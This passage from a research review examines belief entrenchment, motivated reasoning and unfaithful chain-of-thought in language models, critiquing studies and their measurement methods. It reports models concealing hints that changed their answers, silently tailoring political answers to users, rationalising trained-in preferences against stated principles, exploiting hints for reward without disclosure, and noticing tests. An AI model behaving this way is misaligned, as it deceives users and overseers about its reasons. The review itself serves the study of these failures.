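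In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned this rule into a measure for detecting belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leaning, whatever the evidence. Researchers don't need to know the right answers to use it, so they can apply it to questions that nobody can settle.

### How the score works

The measurement needs many questions and two numbers for each, the probability given to a claim before a step of reasoning and the probability after it. He and colleagues fit a straight line to these numbers:

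change in belief = *c* + *M* × prior belief + error.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance of prior belief and change in belief, divided by the variance of prior belief. If the priors didn't help predict the changes, *M* would be close to zero. When *M* is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so beliefs spread apart, and when it is negative, they draw together.

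Suppose *M* is 0.10, and a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.2 on another. The expected changes differ by 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06. If *c* is −0.05, the first belief rises by 0.03 and the second falls by 0.03. The published scores cover a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. The gap between the two beliefs grows from 0.60 to 0.66 after one step, and at the same rate it would reach about 0.97 after five steps.

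A model can break the rule and still have an *M* of zero. If every belief rises by five points at every step, the rise is perfectly predictable, but it changes *c*, not *M*. *M* is also zero for a model that never changes its beliefs, like the stubborn man who satisfied conservation of expected evidence. Despite the name "entrenchment", the score detects beliefs that move further in the direction they already leaned, but doesn't detect beliefs that stay fixed.

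### What He and colleagues found

They tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from three areas:

- forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket;
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments;
- decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

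Each model ran under three conditions: no system prompt, a "critical thinking" prompt with instructions to consider that it might be wrong, and a "prior-conforming" prompt with instructions to argue only for its existing belief. It either reasoned in a chain of thought or debated a copy of itself. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the text and assigned a probability to the claim after each step.

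Of the 54 set-ups with a chain of thought, 51 had a positive score. He et al. report averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review average matches their published scores only if we drop the minus signs. If we keep them, the average is 0.057.

The table averages the published scores over the six models, keeping the signs.

| Set-up | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper review |
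|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no system prompt | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Chain of thought, critical thinking | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Chain of thought, prior-conforming | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |
| Debate, all three prompts | −0.010 | 0.072 | 0.143 |

The critical-thinking prompt lowered the average score in forecasting but made almost no difference elsewhere. All three negative scores came from paper review with the prior-conforming prompt, which is strange because He and colleagues wrote that prompt to produce entrenchment. In paper review, the average score was higher with debate than with a chain of thought, although they conclude that debate reduces entrenchment.

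DeepSeek R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, showed the least entrenchment, though all nine of its chain-of-thought scores were positive. He et al. say they did not study this kind of reasoning systematically.

To check that the score measures something harmful, they compared it with accuracy. In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. On their fitted line, a set-up with a score of zero has a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the Brier score for always saying 50%, and a set-up with a score of 0.04 has one above 0.25. The association remained when they controlled for the model, the prompt and other differences between set-ups.

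The paper describes this link as causal, but a comparison between set-ups can't establish that. The link also has a simple explanation: these models knew little about the events they were forecasting, and a forecaster who knows little scores worse when she moves away from 50%, whatever made her move. The same movement would help a forecaster whose first guesses leaned the right way but were too close to 50%.

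He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the link for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as right answers. r/ChangeMyView has no right answers to compare with. So the evidence that a high score goes with bad reasoning comes from forecasting, where the scores were lowest.

### Whose belief it is

The judge is told to give its belief before reading any of the reasoning, and then its own probability, "as an independent third-party observer", after reading the reasoning so far. When GPT-4o judges a chain written by Llama 4 Scout, the starting point is therefore GPT-4o's belief, and the change is how far Llama's text moves that belief. A positive slope could mean that Llama keeps building on its initial leaning, or that GPT-4o is more easily moved toward the answer it already favors.

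He and colleagues answer that other judges gave similar readings. Three other models' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78. Two human evaluators, who each judged about 20 questions, had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with GPT-4o. He and colleagues conclude that judge bias is very unlikely to explain the results. These correlations support GPT-4o's readings of the level of belief more than its readings of changes in belief. Two judges can agree closely that one claim is likely and another unlikely while both add a few points to whichever side they started on. Even a bias that small could matter, because these scores amount to only a few points per step.

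The judge also receives the whole chain at once and fills in every probability in a single reply. The instructions tell it to use only the text up to each step, but the later text may influence the earlier numbers. If each number leans a fraction *k* of the way toward the next one, unpredictable changes will produce a slope of

*k*(1 − *k*)*V* / (1 + *k*²*V*),

where *V* is the variance of the changes divided by the variance of the priors. With a lean of one tenth, and changes about a third as spread out as the priors, the slope is only 0.01. With a lean of one half it is nearly 0.03. This might account for much of the forecasting result, but it would have to be a very strong effect to explain the scores on r/ChangeMyView. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove it.

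Random error in the judge's readings has the opposite effect. If the judge rates a prior too high, the next reading will probably be lower, so the belief seems to fall. When such errors make up 5% of the variance in the measured priors, a model whose beliefs follow the rule perfectly gets a score of −0.05. Real drift could therefore be larger than the published scores.

Other researchers avoid a judge by getting the belief from the model itself, which can be done in more than one way. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the answer a model would give if it had to stop now from the answer it eventually gives. In 90 reasoning chains where a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, they inserted a sentence stating that a wrong answer was correct. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 32.2% of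 the time. When it could keep reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

How belief is measured matters for the Martingale Score. Zhou and co-authors prove that an exact forecast of the final answer can't drift predictably, because it already averages over everything the model might go on to write. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) measures belief this way, by stopping a chain at several points and sampling many continuations from each. This method can show which answers gained and lost support along the way. But apart from sampling error, it would give every model a Martingale Score of zero, including one whose whole chain justifies its first guess.

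### Timid first guesses

Conservation of expected evidence is about how a reasoner should expect her belief on a single question to change, given her own probabilities. The Martingale Score averages over many questions, so it also depends on how good the initial beliefs were.

A model that is slightly underconfident at first might give 77% when 80% is justified, and 23% when 20% is justified. If one step of reasoning corrects this, the first belief rises by 0.03 and the second falls by 0.03. The slope is then 0.06/0.54, or about 0.11, which is higher than the average for r/ChangeMyView. The model broke the rule, since it could have given the better numbers at the start, but its reasoning improved its beliefs and didn't favour its first leaning regardless of the evidence.

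He and colleagues do not discuss whether the drift might be a correction of timid guesses, but their forecasting results bear on this. If the drift were mostly correction, set-ups with more drift should have been more accurate, but they were less accurate. However, the paper also reports that beliefs moved slightly toward the truth on average, as we would expect if some of the drift were correction. There is no similar evidence either way for the opinions and the paper reviews, where the drift was largest.

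Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, came closer to testing the rule as stated in probability theory. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, and calculated the probability it gave each option every time. The average probabilities across many sequences shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Because these averages come from the model's answers to a single question, overly cautious guesses on other questions can't produce the shift. However, the model was only repeating answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about chains of thought.

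### Thinking without new evidence

A model receives no new evidence about the world while it writes a chain of thought. An ideal Bayesian reasoner changes its beliefs only when evidence arrives, because it already knows everything that follows from what it knows. By that standard, any change of belief during a chain of thought departs from the ideal, even one that comes from working out a sum correctly.

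A weaker version of the rule still seems reasonable. Someone who can't see all the consequences of her beliefs may learn a lot by thinking, but if she can predict which way it will shift her beliefs, she has no reason to wait to shift them. This requires her to know her own habits, which Bayes' rule does not. A predictable drift is therefore evidence that a model could improve its first answers, but only indirect evidence that it reasons in bad faith.

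### Confirmation bias in chains of thought

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for it in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's initial belief by the probability it gave to each multiple-choice option before any reasoning. In their main analysis, which used Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, the model wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and was more likely to keep its answer when its initial belief was strong.

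A person who is rightly sure of something also needs fewer words and seldom changes her mind, so these correlations aren't suspicious in themselves. More worryingly, Mistral-7B also tended to keep its answer when it was confidently wrong. Reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy on these commonsense questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on a set of algebra problems.

Models trained to reason also tend to stay with their first answers. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. Its answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. If its confidence also stayed level, this further reasoning in support of a settled answer would not raise its Martingale Score.

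Much of this persistence is harmless. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that when eight reasoning models reviewed their answers to mathematics problems, over 90% of the reviews confirmed the earlier answer, but that figure includes reviews that confirmed right answers. Shen and Yao (2026) examined wrong answers separately in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, using two Qwen3 models and three sets of questions. With full reasoning, the models repeated between 26% and 62% of the wrong answers they had given without reasoning.

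Even repeated errors need not come from confirmation bias. A model that has learned a false fact will make the same mistake each time, without any bias toward its first answer. Shen and Yao themselves found that when a model's most common answer over 20 separate attempts was wrong, its wrong answers often matched.

Reading the text can help tell the two apart. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b first guesses that something happened "maybe in 2005" and ends up "fairly sure", although the answer is wrong. The study found that models sometimes made up details to support a first guess, which is hard to explain as a correction of timidity.

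### When the evidence changes

He and colleagues left it to later work to test how models respond to new evidence from outside. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in *DERELAB*, using puzzles about made-up things so that models could not rely on remembered facts. For example, a model might be given a general rule about "Kitylus", asked whether it applies to a particular one, and then told that this one is an exception. The puzzle's logic determines the right answer after each new fact.

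The researchers took cases where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. Accuracy was significantly higher after a supporting fact in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type. On puzzles about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right only 3.5% of the time after a defeating fact, 94 percentage points below its accuracy after a supporting one. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points without extended thinking and 1 point with it.

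Thinking did not always help this much. GPT-5-mini, the only other model that Sadhu and his co-authors tested with reasoning on, also had a gap of 67 points on these puzzles. It identified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the claim, but gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them.

The right answer was "yes" after a supporting fact and "no" after a defeating one, so a bias toward answering "yes" would also produce a gap. This may explain part of the result, but such a bias should affect every kind of puzzle, and GPT-5-mini had no gap on puzzles about properties that a subgroup inherits from a larger group.

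Nobody seems to have published Martingale Scores for the leading reasoning models of 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Value Leakage* (2026), which tracks the numerical estimates models make while reasoning. The prompts varied whether a high or a low number would favour a good cause. In every model tested, the first estimate was less biased toward the good cause than the final answer. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 moved its estimates in whichever direction favoured the cause, while Qwen3.6 did not. With somewhat less reasoning, Opus 4.7 often gave a final answer that was more biased than the last estimate in its reasoning, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro. That last shift can't be detected by reading the reasoning alone.

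## Giving a model a motive and watching its reasons change

The *Value Leakage* prompts gave models a good cause to favour, and the models' final answers leaned toward it. Most experiments of this kind use a simpler hint, which points to an answer without being a reason for it, such as an option's position in a list. Researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with the hint, and compare both the answers and the reasons.

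*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tests this on moral questions. It uses posts from a web forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and includes only those where the forum's readers had judged that the writer was. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, received each post twice, the second time with an added sentence saying that an expert thinks the writer is not in the wrong. On at least one post, the model changed its verdict to match the expert's. The writer's behavior was the same in both prompts, but the model answered each prompt only once, with some randomness in its wording, so a single change of verdict could also be due to chance.

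The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team planted cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed authority, or worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

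Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice academic questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Further training to answer correctly raised the rates a little, then stopped helping. When models were trained to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

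### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compare a model's responses to hinted questions with its answers to the same questions without hints, and sort nearly all the hinted responses into three outcomes.

| Outcome | Answer to the plain question | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Some other option | The hinted option |
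| Resistant | Some other option | The same other option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

Suppose the hint points to B, and the model reasons its way to B without mentioning the hint. The outcome is aligned if the model would have chosen B anyway, and motivated if it would have chosen C without the hint. A resistant response is easy to recognise because its answer differs from the hint, but the text of the other two could be word for word the same, so only the plain run can separate them.

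Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three small models each question several times, with a hint toward a different option each time. A model that followed every hint would have argued for A, B, C and D in answer to the same question. None of the three followed every hint, but Gemma-3-4B followed hints more often than Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B.

The strongest kind of hint presented an answer as one the model had already given and asked it to explain its reasoning. The weakest was a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. Models followed hints least often on algebra problems and much more often on commonsense questions, perhaps because it is harder to write a passable argument for a wrong answer in algebra.

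Some motivated outcomes will be due to chance. A model that guessed at random among four options would choose an unhinted option on the plain question and then the hinted option in about 19% of pairs (3/4 × 1/4), even if the hint had no effect. But it would also switch from one unhinted option to another in about 38% of pairs. Mirtaheri and Belkin report that such switches are uncommon, so chance probably explains few of their motivated cases.

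The label "motivated" is broader than motivated reasoning as we have used the term. It applies whenever the hint changed the answer, regardless of how, so it also covers rationalisation and cases where the model openly deferred to an expert, which is often sensible. We have to look at the model's reasons to tell these cases apart.

### How often newer models admit the hint

Young tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer after one of the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,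 and model size predicted them poorly.

These rates are much higher than the ones Chen and his colleagues found, but they are poor evidence that models have become more candid, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its score rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge's criteria for acknowledgement were broader, and that the company serving the model may have updated it.

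Young also scored the same cases with a second method. A program searched the reasoning for keywords, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If it found none, three other models voted on whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The two methods give different results even on which hints models fail to acknowledge.

| Hint | What the prompt tells the model | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and vote |
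|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag gives this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic marking system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone broke into the answer key and found this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

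The professor's opinion is the hint that models almost always disclose according to a word search, but one of those they most often conceal according to Claude Sonnet 4. The results probably differ because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. A chain of thought might note that a professor favours B, state that the model will work the problem out independently, and arrive at B. The word search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, might well not.

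The final reply is less informative than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought and 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the chains and none of the replies. Young interprets this as suppression, but the replies may omit the hint because answers to multiple-choice questions are short and the user asked only for the answer.

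A high admission rate can also mislead, because a model might mention every hint it sees, including those that didn't affect its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) raises this objection to its own finding that reasoning models admit cues far more often than other models do, and compares its results with what random mentions would produce. If a model mentions the hint in 75% of motivated cases and 15% of aligned ones, a mention is five times as likely when the hint changed the answer, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. If it mentions the hint in 90% of both, its admission rate is higher but the likelihood ratio is 1, so we can't tell from its reasoning whether the hint mattered.

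### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating a model's failure to mention a hint as proof that its stated reasons are false. A model's answer depends on too many small calculations for any readable text to list. A chain of thought may therefore omit the hint and still report the rest accurately, in which case they would call it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

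To test this, they took cases in which three small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the model should have given the same answer without it. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one the share reached 60%. They also found that part of a hint's influence on the answer can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

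This is good evidence against the view that silent reasoning is always rationalisation, but a much weaker defence of the reasoning itself. If a professor's opinion leads a model to dwell on the points in favour of B, and those points then produce the answer B, the chain of thought affected the answer. But this is still motivated reasoning, because the model reasoned toward a conclusion that someone had given it. The dots can show that the reasons mattered, but not that the model would have found them persuasive without the hint.

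In their second test, Zaman and Srivastava sampled each hinted question 128 times and estimated how often at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would also mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for Gemma-3-4B was close to 90% at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in tags or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with larger *k* as a sign that responses omitted the hint because they were incomplete, since a model that was hiding the hint should keep hiding it.

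But the chance that at least one response mentions the hint rises quickly with the number of responses, whatever the reason for the omissions. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89). A user who reads one response would still see no mention of the professor 87% of the time. The difference between hints is more interesting. Gemma seems able to mention an expert's opinion but often doesn't, while it hardly ever mentions a tag, no matter how many responses it generates.

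Zaman and Srivastava also warn that training models to do well on hint tests may make them good at mentioning hints. Users could then discount answers when the model says it followed a professor's hint, but the model might still follow such hints as readily as before.

### When the hint is what the user wants

Multiple-choice questions have right answers, but on political and ethical questions, a model that adapts to its user can defend opposite positions to two people without either finding out. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* and ran it on 15 open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

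In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model receives evidence that the user is liberal or, in another version, conservative. This evidence may be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The evidence appears in the user's message or in a document fetched by a software tool. Gema and colleagues kept only answers that took a side on scenarios where the same model had taken no firm position without evidence of the user's views.

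They asked more of the reasoning than a mention. It had to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning states this decision, the share of silent tailoring is

*F* × (1 − *V*).

Across the 15 models, between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the preference, depending on how the model received it. Every model stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent tailoring was also more common with tools for all 15 models. Every model stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference than when it could read it in a summary.

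When models were told to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it shaped the answer, the gap in silent tailoring between tools and messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, this was no improvement, because the gap narrowed through silent tailoring becoming more common with messages. Longer reasoning reduced silent tailoring in both GPT-OSS models, but not in DeepSeek V4 Pro or in Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab.

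The model may sometimes not mention the user's views because they didn't influence it. A model that ignored those views but still took a side would agree with the user some of the time by chance, and would have no decision to side with the user to report. Testing only scenarios on which the model had been uncommitted reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the same model might take a side on a second try. A stricter measure would count only scenarios where the model sides with the liberal user in one version and the conservative user in the other. In those cases it has certainly justified opposite conclusions, although a few would still match the users' views by chance.

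The absolute rates depend on the judge, as they did in Young's study. The main figures use Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. When GPT-5.6-Luna judged the same transcripts, the count of stated decisions was higher for every model, but the main comparisons went in the same direction.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether a reader could detect the tailoring. They gave GPT-5.6-Luna transcripts from eight of the models and had it score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. A transcript that followed the user's preference scored higher than one that did not in 71% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing GPT-5.6-Luna the chain of thought as well as the answer raised this by at most two percentage points, with no clear improvement for preferences that arrived through a tool.

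### Motives that come from training

A preference that comes from training does not appear in the prompt, unlike a hint, which a model can mention and a researcher can remove. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained models to have such preferences and then asked the models to act against them.

They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and three sets of questions. The first set contains 300 harmful requests. The second offers choices between a safe option with a middling outcome and a risky one that could turn out better or worse. The third offers choices between a reward now and a larger one later. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, and the training pushed it toward the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest.

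Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models about 60 new questions per setting, along with a list of principles that called for the opposite of what the training had rewarded. They named most of the settings after what the principles called for.

| Setting | What the training rewarded | What the principles asked for |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Weighing the user's intent and the risks |
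| Risky | Choosing the safe option | Choosing the risky option |
| Safe | Choosing the risky option | Choosing the safe option |
| Now | Waiting for the larger reward | Taking the immediate reward |
| Later | Taking the immediate reward | Waiting for the larger reward |

In all five settings, the models obeyed the principles less as training went on. They usually reinterpreted the principles and seldom rejected them openly. In one case from the Later setting, the principles required the model to choose whatever brought the greatest long-term benefit. The model took the immediate reward and played down the principle about creating value, remarking that "I may not even need it in a year".

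Training in both directions makes this result much more convincing. If only the cautious model had misinterpreted its principles, the cause might have been a badly worded principle or caution that Llama already had. But the cautious model and the risk-taking model each justified the preference they were trained to have with principles that recommended the opposite. Both started as the same model and differed only in which answers were rewarded.

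To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). They told it what motivated reasoning is and which signs to look for, such as vague statements and jumps in logic. The average rating rose during training in every setting.

One of the two researchers then rated 50 of the responses from the Later setting by hand. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. Of the other four, three were two points apart and one was four points apart. When the researchers counted 1 and 2 as genuine and 3 to 5 as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. So the ratings seem good enough to show a trend, though a single transcript's score could easily be off by a point. The check covered only one setting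 at one stage of training, and the human rater knew the hypothesis.

The ratings may also reflect whether a response disobeyed the principles rather than how it reasoned. The larger model could see both the principles and the reasoning, so it could usually tell when a response disobeyed. A rater that gave every disobedient response a high (bad) score would have produced much the same rising curve, and Howe and Carroll note that the fall in genuine reasoning closely tracks the fall in obedience. A fair test of the rater would include responses that disobey a principle for a good reason. If it gave those low scores too, we could be more confident that it was judging the reasoning.

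The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour. In the four settings about risk and delay, it asked the model to say what it believed the right response was before going through the principles. Committing to an answer first makes it tempting to read the principles in that answer's favour. Howe and Carroll reply that the prompt makes clear from the start that the principles are coming. They also ran a version that told the model to follow the principles without first stating a view. The models followed the principles more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell during training and motivated reasoning still rose, though less smoothly.

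Reasoning of this kind can persuade a weak reader that an answer follows the principles when it doesn't.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and report no margins of error. They tested one small model on questions it could answer without reasoning at length, and they say motivated reasoning might be rarer where a model needs its chain of thought to get an answer at all. The experiments give strong evidence that training can produce a motive and that the motive then shapes how a model reads its instructions, but little evidence about how often this happens in the models people use.

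### Reasons written for an answer already given

We often can't tell whether a model settled on an answer before or after it wrote its reasons. We can tell in reverse chain-of-thought generation, a common practice in which the model is given the answer first. Developers who want to train a model to reason often have questions with good answers but no reasoning in between, so they show another model both and have it write the missing steps. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing the answer affects those steps.

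They measure its influence in three ways. The simplest counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning, excluding words already in the question. Another measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer, by comparing how well a model can predict the answer with and without the reasoning.

The remaining measure looks at the writing as it happens. Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next word. Let *Q* be the question, *A* the answer and *R* the reasoning so far. The measure is the average, over every word of the reasoning, of

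entropy given *Q* and *R* − entropy given *Q*, *A* and *R*.

If ten next words are equally likely when the model isn't given the answer, and only two are when it is, its entropy falls from 3.3 bits to 1 bit, and that word contributes 2.3 bits. A large average means that the answer influenced the wording throughout, even if it never appears in the text.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The table shows the three measures on a common scale. Peng and colleagues set the low end using reasoning written without the answer, and the high end using the answer itself, pasted in as the reasoning.

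| Instructions to the model | Answer's words in the text | Steering of each word by the answer | Answer predictable from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond writing the reasoning | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with stronger warnings | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first, then the reasoning | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

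Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of giveaway words but increased the steering. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, since a writer who has to avoid an answer must keep checking against it. Their measurements show the increase but don't establish this cause. Having the model write an outline, which lists steps such as "calculate the ratio" without giving the result, helped on every measure.

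Even the two subtler measures don't reliably detect rationalisation. Of the chains the model wrote while it could see the answer and had no special instructions, 38% scored in the lower half of the scale on both. The model may have worked out some of these problems properly despite having seen the answer, or the measures may have missed the answer's influence. Peng and colleagues add that rationalised reasoning doesn't necessarily look any worse.

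Reasoning written by a model that already knows the answer seems to be worse to learn from. A student model trained on it picks up the habits of a writer who knows the answer, but then has to reason about questions whose answers it can't see. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before this training and 33.3% after it. When a teacher model trained to write outlines supplied the text, the student scored 44.2%.

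Most of that loss probably occurred because the training questions contained little competition-level mathematics, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Every version of the training lowered the score. The fairer comparison is between 33.3% and 44.2%, a difference of about three problems in a competition with only 30. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the difference was 2.5 percentage points, or less than one problem. The outline method also did better on a range of other tests, which makes the overall finding more believable than the mathematics scores alone would.

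### Prompts that motivate people

Psychologists can give people a motive without training them for ten rounds. In a 2014 study, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook described an American energy law to volunteers and told some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. Those volunteers' opinions of the law moved toward their party's position.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave the materials from this study and three similar ones to ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They call these "base" models, meaning ordinary chat models with no assigned personality or party. They used Kendall's tau to compare the models' pattern of average opinions across the experimental conditions with the human pattern. Tau is a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

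No model matched the human pattern well in any of the studies. The best result was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but the same model scored −0.26 in another study. Many models declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues left them out of some comparisons, and only three of the ten answered enough questions in all four studies. Asking the models for reasons along with ratings did not produce the human pattern, nor did assigning them demographic traits, which the researchers tried in only one study.

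Language models are not necessarily free of motivated reasoning. A reminder about party loyalty motivates a person who has a party, but a chat model with no assigned party may have no conclusion for the reminder to make it favor. Howe and Carroll gave their models a preference first, and the models' reasoning then shifted toward it. Both results make sense if a model's motives come mostly from its training and from what the user seems to want, and seldom from the pressures that affect voters. This is only a plausible reading, because the models in the two studies differ in so many other ways.

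Pate and colleagues also analysed only the numbers that models gave, not any reasons, so their analysis can't show whether the reasoning was lopsided, though one result is relevant. In two of the studies, people rated the arguments for and against a policy as well as the policy itself, and their average opinions closely followed their ratings of the arguments, with taus of 0.79 and 0.90. Every model had lower taus, including o3-mini, the most consistent across the two studies, with 0.67 and 0.66. Models' ratings of the arguments were therefore a poorer guide to their opinions than people's were, though noisy ratings could explain this as easily as hidden motives.

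### Motives that nobody planted

The hint experiment works because the researcher knows which hint to remove. With a user's real question, nobody knows which sentence, if any, might have swayed the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen beforehand. Reversed questions have exposed unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue, so a model could pass every hint test and still have leanings that those tests don't cover.

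We also can't turn the published rates into a rate for ordinary use. Young reports that a model followed 40% of the hints, but that figure depends on how forceful the hints were and how hard the questions were, and it doesn't measure how many everyday prompts contain anything comparable. Admission rates have the same weakness, and they are probably higher in these tests than in ordinary use. Most hint tests state the cue plainly in the prompt, whereas a model working through someone's files will usually have to infer what that person wants. Gema and colleagues found that models were less open about their tailoring when they had to make that inference.

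Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. When a plain summary of the user's views appeared in the message, Kimi K2.6 showed signs of noticing in 14.1% of its chains of thought and Inkling in 12.6%. For 11 of the 15 models, the figure stayed below 5% in every condition. Gema and colleagues removed the transcripts in which the judge found these signs, and the gap between messages and tools barely changed. Transcripts in which a model noticed the test but didn't mention it would have stayed in the sample.

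Howe and Carroll rewarded the unwanted behaviour every time, but they doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on examples that contradict its own principles. A few bad examples among many good ones are much more likely. They ask whether a model trained on a dataset with 5% bad examples would reason this way about 5% of the time or learn to ignore them.

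## Whether stated reasons predict answers to changed questions

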